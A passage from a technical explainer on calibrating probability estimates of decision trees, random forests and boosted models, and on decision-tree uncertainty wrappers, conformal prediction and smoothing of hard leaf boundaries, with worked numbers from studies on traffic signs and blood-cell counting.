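It equals the Laplace correction when πₖ = 1/K and m = K. The table compares the estimates for a two-class problem in which 5% of all cases are positive.

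| Positives in the leaf | Frequency | Laplace correction | m-estimate, π = 0.05, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.857 | 0.367 |
| 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.981 | 0.842 |
| 2 of 40 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.143 | 0.033 |

Both corrections have less effect as the leaf grows. The last row shows that the Laplace correction can work badly when a class is rare. Five negative cases are mild evidence against the positive class, yet the corrected estimate is almost three times the base rate. The Laplace correction can also be too cautious when there are many classes. With ten classes, a leaf whose five cases all belong to one class gets an estimate of 6/15 = 0.40 for that class.

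Provost and Domingos grew their trees without pruning, applied the Laplace correction in the leaves and averaged the estimates of many such trees. Nielsen (2012), in *MOB-ESP and other Improvements in Probability Estimation*, used this method as his baseline. He notes that it still has one fault, because it uses the same cases to build each tree and to count the classes in its leaves.

### How deep should a tree be?

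Corrections of this kind adjust the estimates in existing leaves. A tree's depth determines how large those leaves are, which creates a trade-off between calibration loss and grouping loss. Shaker and Hüllermeier illustrate this with a row of input points whose true probabilities they know, and a few training cases of each class. They split the expected multiclass Brier score, which is twice the binary one, into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss.

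| Tree | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| One split | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Fully grown | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.35 | about 0.75 |

Without a split, the tree estimates 0.5 for every point. This happens to be the true average, so the calibration loss is zero, but the grouping loss is high. With one split, the estimates are 0.8 for the left group and 0.2 for the right, while the true averages are 0.75 and 0.25. The split removes most of the grouping loss and adds a calibration loss of only 2 × (0.8 − 0.75)² = 0.005. In the fully grown tree, every leaf is pure, so every estimate is 0 or 1, which is far from the true probabilities.

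The fully grown tree has more grouping loss than the tree with one split, although its leaves are smaller. Calibration compares cases that share a forecast, even if they are in different leaves. A tree with only pure leaves forecasts either 0 or 1, so it sorts the points into two groups, as the single split does. Its groups are worse than those from the single split, partly because one training case has a different class from its neighbours.

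Calibration loss falls as leaves get larger. If the average true probability in a leaf is c and the leaf holds n training cases, the squared error of its observed frequency is c(1 − c)/n on average. For c = 0.75, that is 0.002 with 100 cases and 0.019 with ten. The real error is larger because the algorithm uses the labels to choose its splits, which the formula doesn't take into account.

Shaker and Hüllermeier compared forests whose trees had maximum depths of 2, 4 and 8. They drew 1,000 cases with two features from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one for each class, so that they could calculate every true probability. A maximum depth of 4 gave the best calibration. The best depth will differ on other data because it depends on how much data there is and how strongly the classes overlap.

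### What averaging does in a random forest

A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, averages many trees that differ by design. Each tree trains on its own sample of n cases, which the algorithm draws with replacement from the n available, so some cases occur twice or more and others not at all. The chance that a particular case is missing is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. At each split, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features, commonly the square root of their number. The forest's probability is the mean over its T trees:

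p(x) = (1/T) Σ pₜ(x)

Averaging the trees' estimates reduces noise. Shaker and Hüllermeier trained forests of 5, 50 and 500 trees on the same synthetic data, and the predictions moved closer to the true probabilities with each increase. Averaging also allows finer gradations. A single tree with pure leaves can only output 0 or 1, whereas the average of a hundred such trees can be any whole percentage. Two different inputs seldom share a leaf in every tree, as Nielsen points out, so they generally get different estimates.

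Averaging can also pull estimates away from 0 and 1. If a case is certain to be positive, no tree can give it a probability above 1, so any errors must be too low. For example, if 90 trees estimate 1.0 and 10 trees with less informative samples or features estimate 0.5, the forest's estimate is 0.95. This effect is stronger when the trees disagree more.

Overfitting has the opposite effect. Suppose the features carry no information and the true probability is 0.5 everywhere. In a forest of fully grown trees, about 63% of the trees train on any given case. If the case is positive, each of those trees places it in a pure positive leaf and gives it a probability of 1. The other trees give it 0.5 on average, so the forest's estimate is about 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.82. A new case very close to it gets nearly the same estimate. A forest can therefore be overconfident where the classes overlap and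 underconfident where they are clearly distinct.

Forests were underconfident in two applied studies. In *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome*, a forest predicting how well patients recover after a cardiac arrest outside hospital had a calibration slope of 1.36, compared with 1.00 for logistic regression. The slope is the factor by which the predicted log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), would have to be multiplied to fit the outcomes, so a value above 1 means that the predictions were too moderate. In *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control*, a forest recognising intended movements from the electrical activity of muscles had an ECE of 0.147, which the study attributes to estimates squeezed towards the middle. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.038 and the Brier score from 0.281 to 0.243.

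Some forests count votes instead of averaging frequencies. Each tree votes for the most frequent class in the leaf the case reaches, and a class's probability is its share of the votes. If a class has a frequency of 0.7 in that leaf in every tree, averaging gives it a probability of 0.7 but voting gives 1.0. Voting therefore counteracts the pull towards the middle, sometimes too strongly. In 2008 Henrik Boström found that voting gave better Brier scores and averaging gave better accuracy, but Fernandes Machado and colleagues found that averaging gave both better accuracy and better calibration on credit-card default data. The two methods give the same probabilities when all leaves are pure, so the difference depends partly on how deep the trees are.

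Out-of-bag cases, the training cases left out of a tree's sample, offer a remedy for using the same data to choose the tree's splits and estimate its probabilities. Nielsen sent these cases through the finished tree and added them to the counts in its leaves. The average leaf then holds about 58% more cases, and 37% of the counted cases had no influence on the splits. He also chose from a random subset of features at each split and dropped the Laplace correction, expecting averaging across trees to provide enough smoothing. Together, these changes performed significantly better than the baseline on every measure he used, in tests on 20 data sets, each randomly divided into training and test cases 100 times.

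### How boosting builds up log-odds

Boosting also combines many trees, but it trains them one after another, each to reduce the errors that remain. Where a forest averages probabilities, a boosted model adds up scores and converts the sum into a probability at the end. For two classes the score F is a log-odds value:

F(x) = F₀ + η f₁(x) + η f₂(x) + …, and p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−F(x)))

F₀ is the log-odds of the base rate, each f is a small tree with a number in every leaf, and η is the learning rate, often around 0.1.

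The derivative of the log loss with respect to F is p − y, as it is for the logit of a two-class neural network. Gradient boosting therefore fits the next tree to the differences y − p, which point in the direction that lowers the loss. A common choice for the number in a leaf is

v = Σ(y − p) / Σ p(1 − p), summed over the training cases in the leaf.

Suppose the score starts at 0, so p = 0.5 for every case, and a leaf contains four positives and one negative. The differences add up to 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, the denominator is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, and v is 1.2. With η = 0.1, the score rises to 0.12 and the probability to 0.53. If the same five cases share a leaf again in the next round, the probability rises to 0.56. With further such rounds, the steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.8, where the differences cancel. A single tree with the same leaf would give this maximum-likelihood frequency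 immediately.

If all five cases are positive, the differences never cancel and the log-odds grow without limit. Practitioners prevent this with a low learning rate, a penalty that adds a constant to the denominator, or early stopping, which means adding no more trees once the log loss on held-out cases stops falling.

Adding log-odds can produce much more extreme probabilities than averaging probabilities. A log-odds of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73. If three trees each give that probability, their average is still 0.73, but if three trees each add 1 to a log-odds that starts at zero, the total is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. A boosted model can end up too cautious or too confident, depending on when it stops adding trees.

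Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that boosted trees were especially prone to poor probability estimates. Platt scaling worked well as a remedy. Because of the 2005 finding, Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2018) chose boosted trees for their correction experiments in *Probability Calibration Trees*. The finding predates current boosting libraries such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and recent results are often better. In the cardiac-arrest study, XGBoost had a calibration slope of 0.96 and a Brier score of 0.050, while the forest's Brier score was 0.065.

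### Does a forest need correcting?

The most thorough test for forests is Shaker and Hüllermeier's 2025 study, which covers only two-class problems. It compares seven correction methods with three uncorrected forests. The default forest has 100 fully grown trees, and the large forest has 500. The tuned forest has 100 trees, with the depth, leaf size and other settings chosen by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the rest).

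Platt scaling and isotonic regression are among the corrections. The other five are less familiar:

- Beta calibration multiplies the odds by a constant and lets estimates near 0 and near 1 stretch by different amounts. If s is the forest's estimate, the corrected odds are eᶜ × sᵃ / (1 − s)ᵇ. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 nothing changes. Platt scaling applied directly to probabilities has no such neutral setting, so it distorts estimates that were already right.
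- Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice, with the new case added to the held-out data first as a negative and then as a positive. This gives a lower and an upper probability, which a formula combines into one.
- Parameterized probability adjustment moves every estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards certainty in the predicted class. With a fraction of 0.2, an estimate of 0.7 becomes 0.76. Boström designed it for forests that are too moderate.
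- Curtailment allows a tree to use only those leaves that hold a minimum number of training cases.
- The rank method orders the cases within each tree, combines the orders and applies isotonic regression to the result.

On synthetic data, the researchers could measure the squared distance between the predicted and the true probabilities. They moved two classes from complete overlap to complete separation in 20 steps, with 2, 5, 10 and 20 features. When the overlap was high and there were few features, the default forest and the large forest gave probabilities that were too extreme, and all the correction methods did better. Tuning achieved the same improvement by making the trees shallower. If the classes overlap completely, the best tree has no splits. With more features, the trees became more diverse and the problem shrank. The large forest's failure with high overlap and few features shows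 that adding trees removes noise but not the overfitting that the trees share.

Another experiment varied the number of held-out cases used to fit the correction, from 2% to 100% of the training set's size. Parameterized probability adjustment needed the fewest cases to reach a stable, low error, followed by beta calibration and Platt scaling. Isotonic regression and the rank method needed the most. Even with as many held-out cases as training cases, no correction got as close to the true probabilities as the tuned forest. One likely reason is that tuning, unlike correction after training, can also reduce grouping loss.

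The 30 real data sets range from 130 to 14,980 cases. Their true probabilities are unknown, so the comparison uses the usual measures. The table shows the means over all data sets, using the binary version of the Brier score.

| Method | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default forest | 0.086 | 0.340 | 0.081 |
| Large forest | 0.085 | 0.303 | 0.081 |
| Tuned forest | 0.088 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
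| Platt scaling | 0.090 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 1.022 | 0.080 |
| Beta calibration | 0.093 | 0.424 | 0.092 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.095 | 0.309 | 0.064 |
| Probability adjustment | 0.089 | 0.309 | 0.078 |
| Curtailment | 0.089 | 0.316 | 0.079 |
| Rank method | 0.103 | 1.031 | 0.087 |

No correction was best on every measure. Venn-Abers prediction had the lowest ECE but one of the higher Brier scores, and Platt scaling had the lowest mean log loss but the highest ECE. A significance test on the Brier-score rankings put all three uncorrected forests in the leading group, along with curtailment and probability adjustment. Shaker and Hüllermeier conclude that a tuned forest often matches or exceeds the best corrections, and that a larger forest does about as well on real data.

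Tuning made the forest much worse on one data set of brain-wave recordings, where its Brier score was 0.200, against 0.068 for the default forest. Without that data set, the tuned forest would have the lowest mean Brier score in the table, at 0.084. Two other data sets, both on breast cancer, have identical results throughout and look like the same data counted twice. The ECE values call for particular caution because the study used 20 bins and each test set was a tenth of a data set, which is 13 cases for the smallest.

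Part of the corrections' disadvantage came from leaving the forest with less training data, because the researchers set aside a tenth of each data set to fit them. Out-of-bag predictions avoid this loss, since the prediction for each training case uses only trees that were not trained on it. When the researchers fitted the corrections to these predictions instead, log loss and Brier score improved for every method tested except the rank method. Correcting a forest therefore doesn't require a separate held-out set.

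Calibration can also make a forest's probabilities worse. In *A robust machine learning approach to predicting remission and stratifying risk*, a study of patients with rheumatoid arthritis, the forest was already fairly well calibrated. Beta calibration worsened its Brier score from 0.157 to 0.226 and lowered its accuracy from 84% to 75%. The forest in the prosthetic-arm study improved greatly after correction. Because results on single data sets can differ this much from the average, it is sensible to check a reliability diagram on held-out data before applying any correction.

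Fernandes Machado and colleagues tracked calibration while they tuned forests on the credit-card data to separate defaulters from other customers as well as possible. They warn that such tuning can worsen calibration, and recommend including a calibration measure when tuning if anyone will use the scores as probabilities.

### Smoothing the leaves of a forest

Shaker and Hüllermeier also ran every method with and without the Laplace correction on the 30 data sets. For the default and tuned forests, the correction significantly improved log loss and ECE but worsened the Brier score. For the large forest, it improved ECE, worsened accuracy and the Brier score, and made no clear difference to log loss.

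This pattern fits the way the measures penalise mistakes. Log loss has no upper limit, so it improves most when imaginary cases keep a forest from giving zero probability to a class that then occurs. The Brier score improves little from this, but it is affected by every small shift towards 0.5 in estimates that averaging has already made less extreme.

The Laplace correction uses the same imaginary cases in every leaf and on every data set. More recent methods adapt them. In the Beta-Binomial model, the number of positives in a leaf follows a binomial distribution and the unknown probability has a Beta distribution as its prior, with parameters a and b. The mean estimate after seeing k positives among n cases is

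(k + a) / (n + a + b),

so the prior acts like a imaginary positives and b imaginary negatives. The Laplace correction is the case a = b = 1. Obregon cites work by Pfeifer and colleagues from 2025 that applies Beta-Binomial smoothing to the leaves of random forests after training.

*Bayesian post-hoc regularization of random forests* (2023) takes the prior from the tree itself by adding up the class counts at every node from the root to the leaf. Suppose the root holds 50 cases of each class, the next node 30 positives and 10 negatives, and the leaf 5 positives and no negatives. Starting from a = b = 1, the totals are 86 and 61. These define a Beta distribution, and the final estimate is a point close to its mean, about 0.59 here, compared with 1.0 from the leaf alone. The large nodes near the root dominate the totals, so the effect resembles pruning without removing any splits. The method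 can also smooth away real differences, because the leaf's own cases may hardly count, as in this example.

*RCProb* shows how much raw frequencies can worsen probability estimates in very small groups. It condenses a forest or a boosted model into a short list of if-then rules, each with its own class probabilities. An earlier version used raw training frequencies. Obregon replaced them with smoothed estimates, both in the search for rules and in the final list, and tested the change on 23 data sets. Log loss fell by a median of 71.9% for rules from forests and 62.5% for rules from boosted trees, with no detectable difference in classification performance. The search also produced fewer rules, so not all of the gain comes from better probabilities for the same groups.

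### Tree models and neural networks on tables

Shaker and Hüllermeier compared their forests with other kinds of model on the same 30 data sets. The table gives the average rank among the 11 models, where 1 is best.

| Model | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned forest | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Large forest | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Tuned XGBoost | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Tuned neural network | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
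| Ten neural networks, averaged | 6.7 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The tree models clearly did better on Brier score and log loss. XGBoost had the best log loss but a mediocre ECE, while the neural networks did comparatively well on ECE.

Some of that good ECE has a trivial cause, because a network whose predictions stay close to the base rate is well calibrated but barely distinguishes one case from another. On a software-defect data set where 90.6% of the cases belong to one class, the neural network's accuracy was also 90.6%, the same as always predicting the larger class. Its ECE was only 0.015, against 0.100 for the tuned forest, but the forest had the better Brier score (0.073 against 0.079). On the brain-wave data too, the tuned network was no more accurate than a constant prediction, whereas the default forest reached 93%. The networks were small, with at most four hidden layers, and may have trained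 badly, so the comparison is weak evidence about what neural networks can achieve on tabular data.

Much stronger networks for tables now exist. One is TabPFN, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that its developers trained in advance on a very large number of artificial tables. It takes the labelled training cases and the new cases together as input, and outputs class probabilities without changing its weights. An ordinary network can become overconfident because it can lower its loss by assigning ever higher probabilities to labels it has memorised. TabPFN avoids this source of overconfidence because its training scored its predictions on cases whose labels were not in the input.

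The report on *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) compares the model with XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM on more than 100 business data sets, from fields such as healthcare and finance. On data sets with up to 50,000 cases and 500 features, TabPFN-2.5 did better without tuning than each of the boosted models did after an hour of tuning. The developers ran the comparison on data that are not public. It measured general predictive performance, so it does not show which model is better calibrated.

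*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) measures calibration, though on unusual tables. The columns are embeddings, lists of numbers that other neural networks compute from inputs such as images and text. The table below gives averages over data sets for the smallest and largest embeddings in the comparison.

| Model | Embedding size | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | low | 0.810 | 0.541 | 0.031 |
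| Random forest | low | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.128 |
| TabPFN | high | 0.858 | 0.426 | 0.038 |
| Random forest | high | 0.829 | 0.873 | 0.283 |

With larger embeddings, the forest became more accurate but much worse calibrated. Overconfidence alone cannot explain an ECE of 0.283 at an accuracy of 0.829, because the average confidence would have to be 1.11, and confidence cannot exceed 1. The forest must therefore have been underconfident in many cases. We would expect averaging to cause this when the information is spread over very many columns and each split can use only a few of them. The trees then disagree, and their mean stays near the middle even where most of them favour the right class. This kind of underconfidence is the easiest fault to correct after training, so post-hoc calibration would probably narrow the forest's gap to TabPFN.

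## Can a separate decision tree state another model's uncertainty?

A neural network that recognises traffic signs computes its confidence from the camera image alone. The car may also have a rain sensor and a GPS receiver, and their readings can help predict when the network will be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) calls the network's own confidence an in-model estimate and an estimate from a separate program an outside-model estimate. Post-hoc calibration improves in-model estimates, but the usual methods rely only on the network's outputs, so they can't correct for rain unless those outputs already reflect it.

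An outside-model estimator treats the network as a black box and predicts only how likely its output is to be wrong. The uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019), does this with a decision tree. (*Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability*, also from 2019, uses the same name for a different method without such a tree.)

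### The parts of the wrapper

The wrapper distinguishes three sources of error:

- Model fit: the network has limitations of its own, for example because it had too little training data.
- Input quality: rain, darkness or a dirty lens spoils the image.
- Scope compliance: someone uses the network outside the conditions for which its developers built and tested it, such as a network for German traffic signs in the United States.

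A component called the quality model measures the factors that affect input quality. For example, it can measure rain with a sensor or use a second neural network to detect rain in the image. The decision tree takes these factors as inputs and is trained to predict whether the main network's output is right or wrong. Training therefore groups conditions with similar error rates, so one leaf might contain all distant signs in heavy rain. A leaf's error rate includes every mistake the network makes under those conditions, so it covers errors from both model fit and input quality.

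The scope model collects other information, such as the GPS position, which the wrapper uses to estimate the probability that the network is outside its intended scope. The simplest method is to check fixed boundaries. Another is to measure how much the current inputs differ from the development data. Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute behind the wrapper, has turned such a measure into an uncertainty estimate for traffic signs and person detection.

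Let q be the probability of an error within the scope, and s the probability of being outside it. The probability of a correct output is then

P(correct) = (1 − s)(1 − q) + s × P(correct | outside the scope).

Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* therefore assumes the worst case, in which outputs there are never correct. The last term disappears, and the total uncertainty is

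u = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q).

If q is 1.7% and s is 5%, u is 6.6%.

*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, a poster by Kläs and Jöckel, gives the wrapper's upper limit for the uncertainty of a network that detects a speed limit of 50 in three situations. The limit is 100% at a position in New York, which is outside the intended scope. At a position in Germany, it is 0.2% in dry weather and 1.7% with 7 mm of rain per hour.

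### An upper bound for each leaf

The wrapper's developers send fresh labelled cases through the finished tree so that they don't count errors on the same cases that determined the splits. These calibration cases must also represent the conditions of use. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, trained their tree on images with low, medium and high intensities of each problem, so that rare conditions occurred often enough. For calibration, they used realistic combinations of these problems, derived from German weather records and street locations.

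The wrapper then assigns each leaf an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate. For k errors among n cases, the exact bound (also called the Clopper–Pearson bound) is the value of u that solves

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n, and α is 1 minus the confidence level. If the true error rate were higher than this u, so few errors would have a probability below α. Without any errors, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = α, so u = 1 − α^(1/n). The table shows some bounds at a confidence level of 99.99%.

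| Errors in the leaf | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 8.8% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0.92% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 2.8% |
| 0 of 10,000 | 0% | 0.092% |

Other formulas give different bounds. For 0 errors in 100 cases, the Wilson bound is about 12%, while the normal approximation gives 0%, which would be dangerous here. Kläs and Sembach cite a review by Brown, Cai and DasGupta that covers several formulas for binomial intervals, and Groß and colleagues state their confidence level but don't name a formula. The table's figures therefore show the size of the effect, and a particular wrapper's bounds may differ somewhat.

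A leaf needs many calibration cases to give a low upper bound on the error rate. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 cases in each leaf and a confidence level of 99.9%. At that level, the exact bound for a leaf with 200 cases and no errors is still 3.4%.

### What the bound guarantees

A confidence level of 99.99% means that, if one repeated the calibration many times with new data, a leaf's bound would be below the leaf's true error rate at most once in 10,000 times. This holds for each leaf separately, so in a tree with 50 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 0.5%.

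The bound applies to the average error rate over a leaf. Suppose a leaf contains images taken in dry weather and daylight, and 5% of them were taken through a dirty lens, which the quality model does not measure. If the network is wrong on 20% of those images and on none of the others, the leaf's error rate is 1%. A bound of 1.5% would be correct for the leaf but far too low for any image taken through a dirty lens. A calibrated model can have the same problem, which is called grouping loss.

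The guarantee also assumes that the cases in use resemble the calibration cases. If the share of images taken through dirty lenses rises to 25%, the leaf's error rate rises to 5% and the bound no longer holds even on average. Finally, the formula assumes that the calibration cases are independent, which is often untrue.

### Traffic signs over time

A car approaching a sign takes many pictures of it, so a system can combine the network's outputs by majority vote. Groß and colleagues tested this on series of ten images from a German collection of traffic signs, with nine kinds of added problems, such as rain, haze and motion blur. The network misclassified 7.9% of single images. With voting, the error rate fell to 5.6% on average over the series and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

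Estimating the uncertainty of the vote is harder. If each of ten images has an error probability of 10%, multiplying them gives one in ten billion, but a steamed-up lens can spoil all ten images at once. Groß and colleagues instead gave the wrapper's tree additional factors:

- the share of images that agree with the current vote
- the number of images so far
- the number of different signs the network has reported
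- the sum of the certainties (1 minus the uncertainty) of the images that agree with the vote

They compared this extended wrapper with simpler ways of estimating uncertainty. In the table, overconfidence is the part of unreliability that comes from uncertainty estimates below the observed error rate.

| Uncertainty of the vote | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
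| Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The product has a slightly better Brier score than the estimate for the latest image, but nearly all of its unreliability is overconfidence, so it would be the worse choice for a safety system. The extended wrapper did best mainly because it separated reliable votes from unreliable ones more clearly. Two of the new factors, the share of agreeing images and the sum of certainties, were enough to achieve its score.

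The extended wrapper gave its lowest bound, an error probability of 0.72%, in 65.9% of cases. An exact bound this low at 99.9% confidence needs at least 956 calibration images without an error. However, the researchers made 28 versions of each series with different weather and other conditions, and kept ten images from each version, so up to 280 images could show the same physical sign. These images are not independent, so the true confidence is probably below 99.9%. Still, the wrapper showed no overconfidence on the test images, which came from other series.

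### Counting blood cells

Dependent data caused a visible failure in a medical application. Flow cytometry measures cells one by one as they pass through a laser beam, and experts then sort them into types using plots of the measurements. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to recognise lymphocytes (a group of white blood cells) and three of their subtypes. They used blood samples from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measured events per sample: 33 samples for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. Each network had its own wrapper, with bounds at 99% confidence.

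Doctors need the proportion of each cell type in the sample, so the researchers added up the uncertainties of the individual events. Suppose the network labels 1,000 of 10,000 events as lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 2% each, and the other 9,000 as something else, with an uncertainty of 1% each. The lower limit is 1,000 × 0.98 = 980 lymphocytes, and the upper limit is 1,000 + 9,000 × 0.01 = 1,090. The estimated range is therefore 9.8% to 10.9% of all events.

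These ranges were usually wider for samples in which the network's count was visibly wrong, and they often included the true proportion. But for one sample with a real network error, the range was too narrow. The researchers suggest this may be because events from the same sample are not independent. Their calibration set contained 2.3 million events from only 33 donors, and a problem with one donor's sample can affect thousands of events together. They consider it nearly impossible to collect independent events, because that would take an unrealistic number of blood samples.

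In another sample, the wrapper assigned high uncertainty to a group of cells that the network had probably classified correctly. The experts' manual sorting was less accurate there, and the tree had used labels of this kind to learn where the network and the experts tend to disagree. A wrapper can therefore estimate only how often the network disagrees with the labels, which equals the network's error rate only if the labels are correct.

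### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another outside-model method with a statistical guarantee, but it outputs a set of classes instead of an error probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes sets that contain the true class with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%, whatever model produced the predictions. A common version has three steps:

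1. Choose a score for how poorly a class fits a case, such as 1 minus the network's probability for that class.
2. Calculate the score of the true class for n held-out cases and sort the scores from low to high. For 90% coverage, take the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new case, output every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 held-out cases, the threshold is the 90th score. If it is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. Probabilities of (0.84, 0.11, 0.05) give a set with one class, and (0.48, 0.35, 0.17) give a set with two. According to *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), the method works with any heuristic measure of uncertainty, though a poor one would give less informative sets.

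The guarantee requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. It also holds only on average over all cases. If coverage is 97% for the 80% of images taken in dry weather and 62% for the 20% taken in rain, overall coverage is still 90%. Separate thresholds for dry weather and rain would solve this, but *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) notes that each group then needs its own calibration data. The wrapper similarly needs enough calibration cases in every leaf.

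The conformal method's 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage a user gets typically varies by about 3 percentage points around that average, so it can easily be 87%. The wrapper's bound, by contrast, includes a safety margin for this variation, and the margin is larger for leaves with fewer calibration cases.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared both methods with an in-model approach. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for a single predicted class, which is unsurprising because conformal prediction was not designed for this task. For sets of classes, combining the two methods worked best, producing sets that adapted better to the difficulty of the case and had more reliable coverage for particular kinds of case. The choice between the methods depends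 on whether the system needs one answer with an error probability or can act on several possible answers.

An earlier study by Jöckel and Kläs (2021) compared the wrapper with deep ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks. According to Gerber and colleagues' summary, the wrapper was especially useful under unfavourable conditions, such as limited training data. Developers of the wrapper carried out both comparisons, so tests by other groups would be stronger evidence. Such tests would also be stronger evidence than industry reports such as Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates*, which describes a project with the automotive engineering company IAV but gives no error rates.

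### Choosing the factors in advance

The wrapper's main advantage over a network's softmax output is that its estimates come with reasons people can check. An engineer can follow a case to its leaf, see that the uncertainty estimate is high because of heavy rain and a distant sign, and judge whether that makes sense. During development, the tree can also show that the network needs more training images from heavy rain.

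With this approach, someone has to identify the important factors beforehand and find a way to measure them. In the traffic-sign study, the researchers had added the rain and dirt to the images, so they knew exactly how much of each was present. A car on the road has to rely on sensors that can fail. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) adds that the conditions that affect a model most may be rare in representative data and hard to collect. A leaf for such conditions will have few calibration cases and a high bound, unless the developers merge it with a leaf for easier conditions.

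Adding more factors does not always help. For natural killer cells, a lymphocyte subtype, the flow-cytometry wrapper had a Brier score of 0.0049 with basic factors. Adding factors for how densely and uniformly similar events cluster improved the score to 0.0044, but adding percentile ranks worsened it to 0.0059. For B and T cells, where the networks made very few mistakes, additional factors did not help.

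A wrapper is therefore most useful where engineers know what causes errors and can measure it, as with cameras in bad weather. A wrapper would be harder to build for a network that grades film reviews, because irony is a likely cause of errors and no sensor measures it.

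## What do hard boundaries between leaves do to the estimate, and does smoothing them help?

An uncertainty wrapper, the separate tree that estimates how often another model is wrong, gives every case in a leaf the same estimate. Gerber and colleagues use the example of a pedestrian detector and two distances, 14.9 m and 15.1 m. If the tree splits at 15 m, pedestrians at these distances fall in different leaves and can get very different uncertainties, although the camera images are practically the same. The slides for their study include an example from a pedestrian-detection tree in which they changed only the distance. The uncertainty was 16% at 11.450 m and 43% at 11.451 m.

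Such a threshold is a hard boundary. A car that slows down whenever the uncertainty exceeds 30% could slow down because of that one millimetre. Distance sensors are not precise to a millimetre, so the estimate can flip back and forth while nobody moves.

### Why the leaf averages can still be valid

A tree might assign an uncertainty of 0.05 to the leaf for distances up to 15 m and 0.20 to the leaf for greater distances. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in the nearer leaf and 20% in the farther one, the tree is perfectly calibrated, even though its estimate jumps at 15 m. Gerber and colleagues therefore call the jump unintuitive but not statistically invalid.

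The estimates are wrong at particular distances. Suppose the true error rate climbs gradually, from almost zero at 3 m to 12% at 15 m and 28% at 25 m. The tree's estimate is 7 percentage points too low at 14.9 m and 8 points too high at 15.1 m. It is also too high at 3 m and too low at 25 m, so the errors cancel within each leaf. These errors within leaves are called grouping loss, and a calibration check on the leaves cannot detect them.

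Hard boundaries also have a statistical advantage. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that some form of binning is both necessary and sufficient for a calibration guarantee that holds whatever distribution the data come from. A leaf is such a bin, because many cases share one estimate and an engineer can count how many of them went wrong. If the estimate varies continuously, hardly any two cases share a value, so the engineer can't check it by counting without further assumptions.

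### Averaging over the measurement error

One way to remove the jump is to admit that the measured distance is inexact. Suppose the sensor's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The smoothed uncertainty weights each leaf by the probability that the pedestrian really belongs there:

u(x) = 0.05 × P(true distance ≤ 15 m) + 0.20 × P(true distance > 15 m)

If the sensor reads 14.9 m, the boundary is 0.1 m away, or 0.2 standard deviations. The probability that the pedestrian is really beyond 15 m is 0.42, so the estimate is 0.58 × 0.05 + 0.42 × 0.20 = 0.113. At a reading of 15.1 m, the two probabilities swap and the estimate is 0.137.

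| Measured distance | Hard tree | Averaged over the error |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0 m | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 14.5 m | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| 14.9 m | 0.05 | 0.113 |
| 15.1 m | 0.20 | 0.137 |
| 15.5 m | 0.20 | 0.176 |
| 16.0 m | 0.20 | 0.197 |

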